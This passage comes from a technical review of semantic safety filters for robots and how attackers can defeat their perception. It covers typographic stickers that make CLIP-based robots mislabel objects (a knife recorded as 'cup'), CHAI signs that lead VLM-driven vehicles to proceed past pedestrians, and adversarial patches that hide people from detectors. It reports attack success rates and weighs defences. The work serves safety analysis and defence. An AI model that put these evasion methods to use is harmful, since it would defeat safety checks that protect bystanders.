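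The second test used a real Franka arm that a person controlled remotely. It comprised 40 trajectories, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The team measured the share of time steps at which the robot broke any constraint on hazards, collisions or the arm's own limits. When the arm held a cup of water in a scene containing books, the rate was 70% without a filter and 65% with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, the rate was zero in all 40 trajectories.

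However, the team counted violations against the constraints that the system itself had generated. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the barrier functions for those constraints, a time step counts as a violation when

$$\min\{h_1(x),\,h_2(x),\dots,h_n(x)\}<0$$

If the recognizer labels a laptop "tray", the filter has no function for the space above it. The operator could hold the cup over the keyboard for the entire trajectory, and the recorded violation rate would still be 0%. The result shows that the filter, running 45 times a second, kept a real arm inside the regions it was given, but not that those regions covered every hazard on the table.

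The same limit applies to the team's other demonstrations. In a user study, operators moving a bottle completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it. The filter also cut the share of time spent breaking constraints from 5% to zero. In a real kitchen, it stopped learned motion policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. These tests are good evidence that the filter can enforce a hazard-based rule without slowing people down, provided the system has generated the rule.

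### CORE: a filter that counts observations

The semantic filter treats its map as correct. CORE, a system by Ravichandran and colleagues, instead combines many observations and calculates how often it might miss a hazard. It is designed for mobile robots that enter unfamiliar buildings without a map.

CORE's VLM receives the camera image and chooses its own names for what it finds, so it is not restricted to a fixed list. It combines each name with one of four spatial terms. `ON(floor)` marks a surface the robot may use. `NEAR(table)` marks a solid object, `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` marks the object and its surroundings, and `BETWEEN(cone)` marks the gap in a row of cones. The segmentation model SAM 3 then finds the pixels for each name. If *A* is the set of all pixels in areas marked safe and *B* the set in areas marked unsafe, the robot may use only

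$$A\setminus B$$

meaning the pixels in *A* that are not also in *B*. This gives CORE a cautious default, since an area counts as safe only if the VLM has marked it as such. If the VLM forgets to list a table, the table's pixels are still not part of the floor, so the robot should not drive into it. But the wet area around a warning sign *is* part of the floor. If the VLM overlooks the sign, the robot still avoids the sign itself and treats the wet floor as safe. As with the laptop, the protection that depends only on physical shape survives, and the protection that depends on recognising the hazard is lost.

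CORE uses depth measurements to project the pixels onto a floor grid with cells 20 centimetres wide. Each cell keeps a running count of safe and unsafe points. The system estimates the probability that the cell is safe as

$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

and counts the cell as safe if the result is at least 0.5. The barrier function *h* is the distance to the edge of the resulting safe region.

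In an example with invented numbers, each camera frame adds 20 points to one cell of wet floor close to a sign.

| Frames so far | Safe points | Unsafe points | Estimated probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in which the VLM recognises the sign | 0 | 60 | 0.00 | Unsafe |
| 4 more in which it misses the sign | 80 | 60 | 0.57 | Safe |
| 1 more in which it recognises the sign | 80 | 80 | 0.50 | Safe |
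| 1 more in which it recognises the sign | 80 | 100 | 0.44 | Unsafe |

The filter gives a single clear sighting of a hazard no more weight than a single failure to notice it. After seven frames, the wrong points outnumber the correct ones and the filter lets the robot onto the wet floor, although the VLM has recognised the sign three times. The eighth frame produces a tie, which the filter also counts as safe.

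With a higher threshold of 0.9, the cell would have stayed unsafe throughout, but a higher threshold also lets a few stray points block a harmless route. Even at 0.5, noise in the simulated depth measurements created "ghost obstacles" that stopped the robot from completing a safe task.

The robot also has limited time to correct a mistake. CORE discards measurements closer than 3 metres, because nearby obstacles block the camera's view of the wider scene, and those beyond 7 metres, where depth estimates are poor. Once the robot is within 3 metres of a cell, the count for that cell stops changing. At CORE's top speed of 0.35 metres per second, the robot crosses this 4-metre band in about 11 seconds. The VLM takes 4.4 seconds on average to answer, so the robot may get only two complete answers before the count is final.

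### The theorem on missed hazards

The barrier-function inequality protects the robot only from regions that the system has detected. CORE explicitly assumes that perception identifies an unsafe area before the robot enters it, and its Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on how often that assumption will fail.

The theorem relies on a detection probability *m*(*r*), the chance that one new observation will reveal an unsafe region at distance *r*. If each observation has a reasonable chance of revealing a hazard, and the robot moves slowly enough to make several observations, it will probably notice the hazard before reaching it.

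The proof follows the distance *r* to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not yet detected. It converts this distance into a danger score,

$$D=\frac{c}{r+\ell}$$

where *c* and ℓ are positive constants. The score rises as the robot approaches the region and reaches its maximum, *c*/ℓ, when the robot enters it. The robot must make enough observations to keep the expected score low:

$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le(\delta-\gamma)\,\frac{c}{\ell}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad P(\text{the robot ever enters an unsafe region})\le\delta$$

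The step from left to right uses Ville's inequality. Under this inequality, a quantity that is never negative and is not expected to rise from one moment to the next has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, a 10% chance of reaching 10 times, and so on. Entering an unsafe region would require the danger score to reach 1/(δ − γ) times its permitted average, so the probability is at most δ − γ. Adding γ, the share of situations in which the VLM may fail completely, gives δ.

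The VLM's errors can be correlated. If it misses a sign because the sign is partly hidden or has an unusual design, it will probably miss it in the next frame too, so extra looks help little. The developers therefore set aside a share of situations, γ, as worst cases and use a cautious value of *m* for the rest.

They based the detection rate on a test in which the VLM identified 85% of unsafe areas in 100 images, and lowered it to 75% to allow for sampling error. They assumed the robot would get three looks at a hazard over 4 metres. With these values, they found a certificate for δ = 0.1, which means at least 90% of trajectories should be safe.

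The certificate's 90% guarantee assumes that each look has a 75% chance of success in every situation, which the developers acknowledge is "not conservative". The main text describes reserving a third of the permitted risk for worst-case situations, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ to zero. The developers also give the result for the opposite extreme, in which the VLM always fails in a quarter of situations and almost never fails in the others. More looks do not help in that case, and the guarantee falls to 75%.

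The number of looks matters less. The calculation used a latency of about three seconds, which allows three looks in 4 metres. The measured average of 4.4 seconds would allow two. If the errors were independent, the robot would still miss only about 6% of hazards with two looks.

The developers compare the certificate with the simulated tests, where CORE prevented unsafe actions in 28 of 30 runs (about 93%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 78% to 99%, so the result is consistent with the certificate but gives it little support.

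### When someone else chooses the scene

The theorem requires *m* to be accurate for all but a share γ of the situations that the robot encounters. This may be reasonable in a hospital where staff put out ordinary warning signs, but not if someone is trying to deceive the robot. An attacker who finds one sign that the VLM consistently misses can put it in every corridor. Every situation the robot encounters is then a worst case, the detection probability is close to zero, and repeated looks produce the same mistake. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption is false, so the 90% figure no longer applies.

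A different calibration method removes part of the problem. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that must avoid obstacles in unfamiliar rooms. They took around 400 rooms with known obstacle positions and calculated, for each room, how much the detector's boxes would have to grow to cover every obstacle from every viewpoint the robot's planner might use. They then chose an enlargement big enough for nearly all of the rooms. In a new room, the chance that any obstacle extends outside the enlarged boxes is at most ε, a limit the user sets.

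Because this method considers the worst viewpoint in each room, its guarantee holds even when errors are correlated from one frame to the next. Dixit and colleagues also calibrated a version on the average over viewpoints. In 100 new simulated rooms, that version missed more obstacles than its limit allowed at every setting they tried, while the worst-viewpoint version stayed within its limits. CORE's 85% is also an average over images, which is a reason for caution about it.

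However, the guarantee covers only the locations of obstacles, not their identities, and it holds only for rooms from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. An attacker who rearranges the room changes the distribution. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that guarantees of this type "collapse" after such a shift. Their solution is to measure a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density, and generate new calibration data to match. That works for changes a robot can measure, such as the number of cars around it, but a robot has no similar measure of how misleading a sign is.

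Developers could include known attacks in the calibration set. The measured error rate would then be valid for those attacks, provided they occur as often in deployment as in the calibration data. It would not cover an attacker who invents a new attack or always uses the most successful known one.

### Which part of CORE failed

Ravichandran and colleagues distinguished failures by cause, separating context failures, in which the VLM did not supply the right constraint, from grounding failures, in which the system had the right constraint but missed the object or put the region in the wrong place. They also tested a version of CORE that received the correct constraints in advance, and another in which a language model wrote general rules before the robot had seen the building.

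| Version | Runs | All tasks completed correctly | Unsafe tasks prevented | Context failures | Grounding failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, simulation | 60 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Correct constraints supplied, simulation | 60 | 98.3% | 96.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| General rules written in advance, simulation | 60 | 55.0% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 1.7% |
| CORE, Boston Dynamics Spot robot | 30 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 3.9% | 9.0% |

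Half of the runs in each row were unsafe tasks, in which the nominal controller tried to lead the robot somewhere it should not go. The other half were harmless, so stopping the robot was a mistake. Together, the columns show that both of CORE's wrong approvals in simulation were context failures, while its one grounding failure was a wrong refusal caused by a ghost obstacle. When the robot had the correct constraints from the start, one unsafe task out of 30 still went ahead because of a grounding failure.

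Two of the four failures on the Spot robot were wrong approvals of unsafe tasks, both caused by grounding failures. The other two were in harmless tasks, one caused by a grounding failure and one by an overcautious constraint. The percentages in the last row do not match these counts exactly, since three failures out of 30 would be 10%. The real robot used a noisier depth camera, and the team had to add a second model to fill in its measurements, which may explain part of the difference between the simulated and real results.

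One of the context failures in simulation shows how much the categories depend on the system's design. In a hospital, the nominal controller was leading the robot towards a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image. The VLM listed the floor, a trash can and a table, wrote that there were "no hazards or social entities", and marked the whole floor as safe. In the other four trials of the task, it recognised the sign and produced the right constraint.

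This counts as a context failure because the VLM, which reasons about safety, made the mistake. But the VLM's written answer suggests that it did not recognize the sign, which would make this a recognition error, like a knife missing from a scene graph. The VLM may instead have recognized the sign and left it out, because the prompt instructed it to omit anything too far away to matter yet. In either case, SAM 3 never searched for a sign because the VLM had not named one. The simulated results therefore cannot show that CORE's reasoning is less reliable than its recognition.

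Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of VLM. In the test of 100 images, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that CORE used identified 85% of unsafe areas correctly, and the 12-billion-parameter version identified 67%. Qwen3-VL 30B, a larger model, identified 73% and took nearly 27 seconds per image. At CORE's top speed, the robot would travel more than 9 metres in that time.

### The 3D risk-field system

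The filter by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues is the newest of the three and addresses a weakness in each of the other two. Brunke and colleagues describe the scene to their language model only as a list of object names. CORE's VLM receives the image but not the task, so it produces the same forbidden areas whether the robot is carrying coffee or a sponge. The newest filter gives its VLM both the image and the task.

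The VLM can reject the task, as it should if someone asks the robot to put a metal cup in the microwave. Otherwise it names a pair of objects and a relation to avoid, such as "cup", "laptop" and "above". SAM 3 finds both objects, and the software turns the laptop's 3D points into a smooth field of risk that extends upwards. The software checks the corners, face centres and centre of a box around the cup, so it can detect that the edge of the cup is over the laptop even if the gripper is not. The filter still depends on the VLM's labels, because SAM 3 searches for the objects the VLM names. If the VLM labels the laptop a tray and identifies no hazard, the software won't create a field above it.

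Sosa Guzmán and colleagues report how often the robot completed the task, how often it did so without entering a hazardous region, and how much of its path lay inside one, but they do not report failures by cause.

| Simulated task with an avoidable hazard | Completed | Completed safely | Completed with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer near a plant | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Moving a cup next to a laptop | 70% | 60% | 10% |
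| Moving a raw steak that drips | 76% | 58% | 18% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. These violations are wrong approvals, but the published rates do not show whether the VLM missed the hazard, SAM 3 outlined the wrong area, or the motion controller failed to stay outside a correct region. Unlike the violation rate for Brunke and colleagues' filter, these rates can include violations caused by missed hazards. The scoring cannot have relied on each method's own list of hazards, because a comparison method with no hazard reasoning also received violation rates.

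In a separate test of the VLM stage, the team measured how many hazards each of seven VLMs missed. With the system's structured answer format, the miss rate ranged from 3.8% for GPT-6 to 60.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o, which the team chose for the other experiments partly because of its lower cost, missed 7.5%. If that rate also applied to the three tasks above, missed hazards would account for only some of the violations, and the rest would have come from errors in locating the objects or controlling the arm.

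The format itself reduced GPT-4o's missed hazards from 25.0% to 7.5% and stopped it from rejecting acceptable tasks, which it had done in 79.8% of cases. But it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's missed hazards from 0.7% to 23.6%. A developer who replaced the VLM with a newer one would have to measure the miss rate again.

The simulated results also suggest that some errors are systematic. The team tested ten arrangements of the objects in each scene and ran the whole set three times. For the drawer and the laptop, the rates of completion and safe completion were the same from run to run. This would happen if the system failed on the same arrangements every time, in which case repeating the attempt would not help.

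## Printed words that rename objects for a household robot

Even without access to a robot's software, an attacker can change the labels its checker depends on. In a typographic attack, someone places written words in view so that a recognition model labels an object by the words instead of its appearance. A knife beside a note that reads "cup" may enter the scene graph as a cup.

### How a written word changes a label

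The best-known target is CLIP, the model that Brunke and colleagues' motion filter uses to name objects. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web, rewarding it for matching each image with its own caption. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop front, so a model that can read them will match more pairs correctly. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits this training objective with both CLIP's object recognition and its ability to read.

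Goh, Olah and colleagues first described the weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They found units inside CLIP that respond both to a thing and to text associated with it. One responded to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder reported another of their examples, in which CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. OpenAI pointed out that the attack requires "no more technology than pen and paper".

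Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how the written word reaches the embedding. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small squares and combines information from them into a single summary. Components called attention heads control how much each square contributes. Information about the object builds up gradually across layers, but information about the word arrives abruptly in the second half of the network, through a few heads. In the smallest model they studied, they singled out 8 of the 144 heads. In one example, suppressing such heads raised the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4% for a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it.

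*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) describes the effect as a push on the image's embedding towards the meaning of the word. A simplified formula shows when the push is strong enough. Let *v* be the embedding of a knife without any writing, *w* the direction of the push, λ its strength, and *t* the embedding of each query word. The label changes from "knife" to "cup" when

$$\lambda\,w\cdot(t_{\text{cup}}-t_{\text{knife}})\;>\;v\cdot(t_{\text{knife}}-t_{\text{cup}})$$

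The right-hand side is the lead that "knife" had before the word appeared. If the knife is half hidden and its lead is small, a weak push from the word is enough to change the label. The same paper reports a non-negligible number of cases in which the new label differed from the written word. This makes little difference to a rule about knives, because the knife disappears from the graph whether the new label is "cup" or "spatula".

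### Tests with handwritten notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of real handwriting on object recognition. It used 1,162 photographs of objects in homes, shops and traffic settings, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside the object, and a copy of each photograph with the writing covered up. The 99 image-text models tested, most of them variants of CLIP, had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Handwritten words lowered their accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and digitally added words lowered it by 36 points.

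Accuracy varies widely around the average. The table gives results for a few of the models, including some chat models that combine an image encoder with a large language model.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
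| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse than the others at every size. One CLIP architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the attacked photographs, depending on its training dataset. Larger image-text models were not better protected, but chat models with larger language models usually resisted better. Larger notes caused more errors, which fits the formula if a larger note gives a stronger push.

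The test offered only two names, and the attacker's word was always one of them. The attack could be weaker against a robot whose query list doesn't contain that word. But a robot told to fetch a cup must look for cups, so the name of the requested object is always on its list.

### A sticker with the name of the requested object

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this case on a simulated household robot. They used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a robot must find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and put it down in a given place. HomeRobot's standard software finds and names objects with a detector called DETIC. They added a CLIP classifier that could override DETIC's label.

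For each object that DETIC finds, the modified software crops the image around the object and measures how similar the crop is to the name of the requested object, or goal. If *s*ᵢ is the similarity for object *i*, the label is

$$\text{label}(i)=\begin{cases}\text{goal} & \text{if } s_i=\max_j s_j \text{ and } s_i>0.28\\ \text{DETIC's label} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot stores the result in a 3D map and uses it to plan. In each trial, the researchers put a sticker with the goal object's name in the home and left the real object in place. They counted the attack as successful if the robot picked up anything other than the real object.

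The benchmark has 1,199 episodes, each with its own combination of home, requested object and starting position. The standard robot performs poorly even without stickers, and Iranmanesh and Liu wanted only episodes in which they could attribute a change in behaviour to the sticker.

| First failure without a sticker | Episodes | Used in the test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 860 | No | – |
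| Picking it up | 159 | No | – |
| Reaching the destination | 121 | No | – |
| Putting it down | 49 | Yes | 33 |
| None | 10 | Yes | 7 |

The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 eligible episodes, or 67.8%. Iranmanesh and Liu call this figure exact because they used every eligible episode. The success rate in other homes is much less certain. If the 59 episodes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 78%. The episodes also come from the 5% in which the robot could already do nearly the whole task.

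The pool would have tripled to 180 episodes if it had included the 121 in which the robot picked up the object and first failed on the way to the destination. Those episodes could have shown whether a sticker made the robot pick up the wrong object, which is how the paper defines success. Iranmanesh and Liu left them out because they wanted to show the robot carrying the wrong object all the way to its destination.

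The researchers positioned the stickers to be easy to see and to come into view before the real object, so the 67.8% success rate applies to well-placed stickers. The paper calls the viewing conditions uncontrolled, but this placement partly controlled them. In the 19 failed attacks, the robot behaved exactly as it did without a sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu conclude that the similarity score never passed the threshold in these cases because of the viewing angle, an obstruction or a poor crop.

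A single false label could affect what the robot did for the rest of an episode. Sometimes the robot saw the sticker early, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then returned to the stored position to pick up the object. In all 40 successful attacks, it acted on the label in its map and did not check the object again before grasping it.

### The three knives

In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it picked up a knife standing in front of the sticker.

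The knives had no writing on them. DETIC had correctly drawn a box around each one, but the box was rectangular, so it included part of the sticker behind the knife. CLIP computes one embedding for the whole crop and doesn't separate the object from its background. The word in the background pushed the score above the threshold, and the system gave the knife the name of the object the user had asked for. Iranmanesh and Liu note that the developers of TidyBot, another robot that uses CLIP, had already seen it name an object after something in the background.

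These three cases matter most for hazard-based rules. A robot that delivers a sticker instead of a cup has failed at its task, but it has probably not done anything dangerous. A robot that carries a knife listed in its map as a "cup" is holding a hazard recorded under a harmless name.

No safety checker was running in the experiment, so its effect on a verdict is a matter of inference. Suppose the user had asked for a cup to be taken to a table where a child was sitting, and the checker built its scene graph from the robot's map. The checkers described earlier would probably have responded as follows:

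- **Wu and colleagues' logical reasoner** would find a child and a cup in the graph but no sharp object, and return "safe".
- **RoboGuard** would approve the plan, as in the earlier example of the knife labeled "spatula".
- **Brunke and colleagues' motion filter** takes the identity of the held object as given. If the robot's software supplied "cup", the filter would keep the knife upright, as if it could spill, but would have no reason to keep the blade away from the child.

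All three would be wrong approvals. A checker might still list the knife if it had its own camera or detector, or if it received DETIC's original label and DETIC had been set to look for knives. The modified software discards that label whenever it uses CLIP's instead. Keeping both labels would at least let the checker detect the mismatch and then refuse or ask the user.

The experiment can't show how often this would happen. Three knives in 59 episodes is 5%, but that figure depends on how often a knife happened to stand in front of a sticker. The researchers were not trying to disguise knives, and someone who was might succeed more often. The paper also doesn't report a run with a blank sticker, which would have helped confirm that the word caused the three errors.

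### Why a higher threshold did not help

Raising the threshold for overruling DETIC might be an easy fix. Iranmanesh and Liu found that CLIP's scores fell into two separate ranges in a set of episodes without stickers.

| What the crop shows | Similarity to the goal's name |
|---|---|
| Other objects | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| The requested object | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| A sticker with the object's name | 0.28 to 0.30, by Iranmanesh and Liu's account |

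A threshold of 0.28 separates cups from other ordinary objects, but not from the word "cup" on a sticker. Raising it to 0.30 would make the classifier reject almost every sticker but also almost every real cup, so the robot could no longer do its job. Lowering it would only let in more wrong objects. Iranmanesh and Liu reasoned from the score ranges and do not report repeating the attack at other thresholds, but because the ranges overlap, no setting is likely to work well.

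Part of the problem is that the classifier measures only how much each crop resembles the requested object, not how much it resembles a knife. A knife with a sticker behind it might score 0.29 for "cup" and higher for "knife", but this software would never calculate the second score. Comparing each crop with a list of hazards as well would provide that score, although the SCAM results suggest that the crop would often still score higher for the written word.

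### Whether the original detector has the same weakness

The 67.8% figure comes from a robot that Iranmanesh and Liu modified for the experiment. They say they added the vulnerable classifier because the standard HomeRobot relies on DETIC alone, while many newer robots name objects with CLIP or a similar model. They also report that printed words fooled EmbCLIP, a navigation robot built by others, but give no success rate for it. The concern extends beyond the modified robot because Brunke and colleagues' filter also relies on CLIP.

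They go further and state that DETIC is not vulnerable to printed words, because it does not use a joint embedding of images and text. The paper that introduced DETIC contradicts the reason they give. Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision*, calculate the scores for an image region as

$$s=Wf$$

where *f* is a list of numbers describing the region and each row of *W* is CLIP's text embedding of a category name. Training adjusts *f* to match the embedding of the right name, so regions and words do share a space.

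DETIC lacks CLIP's image encoder. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate image network on labeled boxes and labeled pictures, and did not train it to copy CLIP's image features. This training rewards reading printed words less than CLIP's does, so DETIC may well resist stickers. Some versions took their labels from web captions, which could restore part of that reward. Iranmanesh and Liu do not report testing the unmodified robot with stickers, so its resistance remains an assumption.

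A detector built on CLIP's image encoder is vulnerable to misleading printed words. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, tested RegionCLIP, whose image encoder is a further-trained version of CLIP's. They pasted a wrong word inside the box around every object in a standard set of photographs. Even when they gave the detector the correct boxes, its average precision fell from 65.5 to 25.0 out of 100.

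### Defences that change the model

Azuma and Matsui's own defence, Defense-Prefix, puts one trained "word" in front of every category name, so that the detector compares an image with something like "a photo of a [prefix] dog". They trained the prefix on pairs of pictures with and without a misleading word. The training objective rewards the right answer on the altered picture and keeps the answers on the original picture the same as before. The image encoder does not change, so developers can add the prefix to an existing detector. With RegionCLIP and correct boxes, the prefix raised the score under attack from 25.0 to 41.0, recovering about 40% of the loss. When the detector had to find the boxes itself, as it would on a robot, the prefix recovered only about 18%.

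Hufe and colleagues' method, Dyslexify, switches off the attention heads that carry written words into the summary. It tests the heads one at a time and stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures drops by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues look for such heads without labeled pictures and compare their method with the two earlier ones. The table shows the share of photographs that CLIP named correctly, averaged over five model sizes. The last three columns each cover a set of photographs with misleading handwritten notes.

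| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, best for RTA-100 | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, best for Disentangling | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |

The defences reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures very little, but they leave many errors. On RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs and is the largest of the three sets, the best method still misnamed about three in ten objects. Time and data are no longer much of an obstacle. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports finding the relevant parts of a model in under a minute, using 1,280 images.

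Making a model worse at reading can also reduce safety, because a household robot may need to read "bleach" on a plain bottle or "hot" on a sign. Dyslexify lowered CLIP's accuracy on a word-recognition test by 8 to 30 percentage points. Liu and colleagues offer a version that suppresses a head only when it responds unusually strongly, which spares pictures without text. This version would probably still suppress the word "bleach", because the heads respond to accurate labels as well as false ones.

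Dyslexify may also be less effective for chat models, because it protects the summary of the image, while many chat models also use information from the individual squares, which can still carry the written word. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters for any checker that relies on a vision-language model.

### Text detection, several views and a second look

A simpler approach is to find the writing and blur it before the image reaches CLIP. Hufe and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-100 pictures with added words, and it beat Dyslexify at every model size. For one of the larger models, accuracy rose from 46.7% without a defence to 79.6% with blurring, compared with 68.8% for Dyslexify. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring adds computation for every image and removes useful writing as well as misleading writing. The words in this test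 were computer-printed and pasted on, which probably makes them easier to find than handwriting at an angle.

Iranmanesh and Liu argue that a better classifier is not enough, because one error can stay in the map for the rest of the episode. They propose three changes to the robot's software:

1. The robot stores a label only after confirming it from several angles or distances.
2. A text detector flags any crop that contains printed words, and the robot checks the label in some other way before storing it.
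3. The robot classifies the object again from a new image immediately before grasping it.

They did not test any of the three. Their results give some reason to doubt that the first and third would stop most of the attacks. A sticker that is easy to read from one angle is often easy to read from another, so errors from different angles are correlated, as they can be in CORE. The sticker was also still in the robot's view during the grasp, so running the same classifier again with the same question would probably give the same answer in the 37 cases where the robot picked up the sticker.

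The prospects are better for the knives. The sticker was behind each knife when viewed from one direction, so the robot might have moved it out of the crop by stepping to the side. The software could also use the outline that DETIC draws around each object to remove the background before passing the crop to CLIP, though that would not help if the writing were on the object. A second look would be even more useful if the robot used a different model and checked for a knife instead of a cup.

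Studies have tested Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and blurring only on still images, measuring the share of correct names. None measured whether a robot picked up fewer wrong objects or whether a checker approved fewer forbidden actions.

### Signs that give the robot orders

Written words can also mislead a robot by telling it what to do, rather than by renaming an object. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied the use of such signs against systems in which a large vision-language model takes in an image of the scene and writes the next decision in words, such as "stop" or "land here". The attacker has no access to the robot but can place a sign in its camera's view.

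In one example, a driving system that used GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's appearance but kept the word, the system decided to go ahead. Signs optimised in both wording and appearance succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials on a system for tracking objects from the air, 81.8% on the driving system and 72.8% on a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate was at least 87%.

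These rates are not comparable with the 67.8% for the sticker, since the systems, the tasks and the definitions of success all differ. The two attacks also corrupt different things:

| | A word that renames an object | A sign that gives an order |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The label in the scene graph | The robot's decision or plan |
| Example | A knife enters the graph as "cup" | The robot proceeds although it has detected pedestrians |
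| What a separate checker receives | A sensible plan and a false graph | A dangerous plan and possibly a correct graph |

The last row is an inference, but it matters in practice. If an instruction on a sign leads a robot to plan to hand a child a knife, a checker that still has "knife" and "child" in its graph can reject the plan. RoboGuard was designed for dangerous plans of this kind. But if a printed word has caused the knife to be labeled as a cup, the same checker has no basis for rejecting the plan.

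Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to the other. GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points in the SCAM test, yet it ran the driving system that obeyed the "Proceed" sign. Hufe and colleagues did not test Dyslexify against attackers who adapt to it, arguing that the usual optimisation methods do not work on written words. But in CHAI, Burbano and colleagues optimised their signs using only the target model's answers, so an attacker could plausibly search in the same way for words that get past Dyslexify.

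## Patches and planted triggers that hide or rename what a detector sees

A sticky note can rename a knife only if the recognition model responds to written words. An adversarial patch, a printed or pasted pattern optimised to make a recognition model fail, works without words and can remove a person or object from the scene graph. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) credits DPatch (2018) as the first patch attack on object detectors. DPatch is now mainly of historical interest. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which limited how long each attack could run, it lowered a detector's accuracy by only about 6%.

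Patches can rename objects as well as hide them. In an example from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a printed patch changed a detector's label from "bicycle", with a confidence of 0.95, to "motorbike", with 0.36. A robot that discarded labels below 0.5 would have no entry for the bicycle, so the same patch can rename or hide an object depending on the robot's confidence threshold.

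### What a patch suppresses

A detector reports nobody when every candidate region *k* has a score *s*ₖ for "person" below the threshold γ:

$$\max_k s_k<\gamma$$

A patch that hides a person lowers the highest of these scores. In a closed-set detector, which recognizes only the classes it was trained on, the score is the model's confidence in the class "person". In an open-vocabulary detector, it is the similarity between the region and the word "person", the same kind of score the detector used to choose between "knife" and "spatula" in the earlier example.

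A VLM writes its answer piece by piece and has no such score to compare with a threshold. Some VLMs begin every box with a special marker, and a patch that makes the marker unlikely can stop the model from writing a box. Others write the coordinates as ordinary text, and a patch can make those coordinates wrong but usually doesn't stop the model from writing a box.

### Eleven models and a patched person

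*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compares three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five VLMs small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The researchers used full access to each model to make a separate patch for it, then digitally pasted the patch onto the middle of a person in each image. The main test used 331 photographs, each showing exactly one person.

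Any square on someone's chest hides part of the body, so some failures have nothing to do with the pattern. To exclude them, the researchers first covered the same area with a plain grey square. They counted only the set *G* of images in which the model still located the person:

$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i$$

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if the patch makes the model fail to locate the person in image *i*, and 0 otherwise. The model locates the person if one of its boxes has an overlap of at least 0.5 with the correct box, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

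Suppose the grey square hides 10 people out of 100 and the patch hides those 10 and 45 others. The failure rate excludes the first 10, so it is 45 out of 90, or 50%. This allows a fair comparison between models, but a safety estimate should count all 55 hidden people, because a child hidden by the grey square is as unprotected as one hidden by the patch.

Liang and colleagues divided the failures into three kinds. In an omission, the model outputs no box. In a substitution, it puts a box on the patch instead of the whole person. In a displacement, it outputs a box that fits neither the patch nor the person.

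| Model | Type | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Closed-set | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | Closed-set | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Closed-set | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
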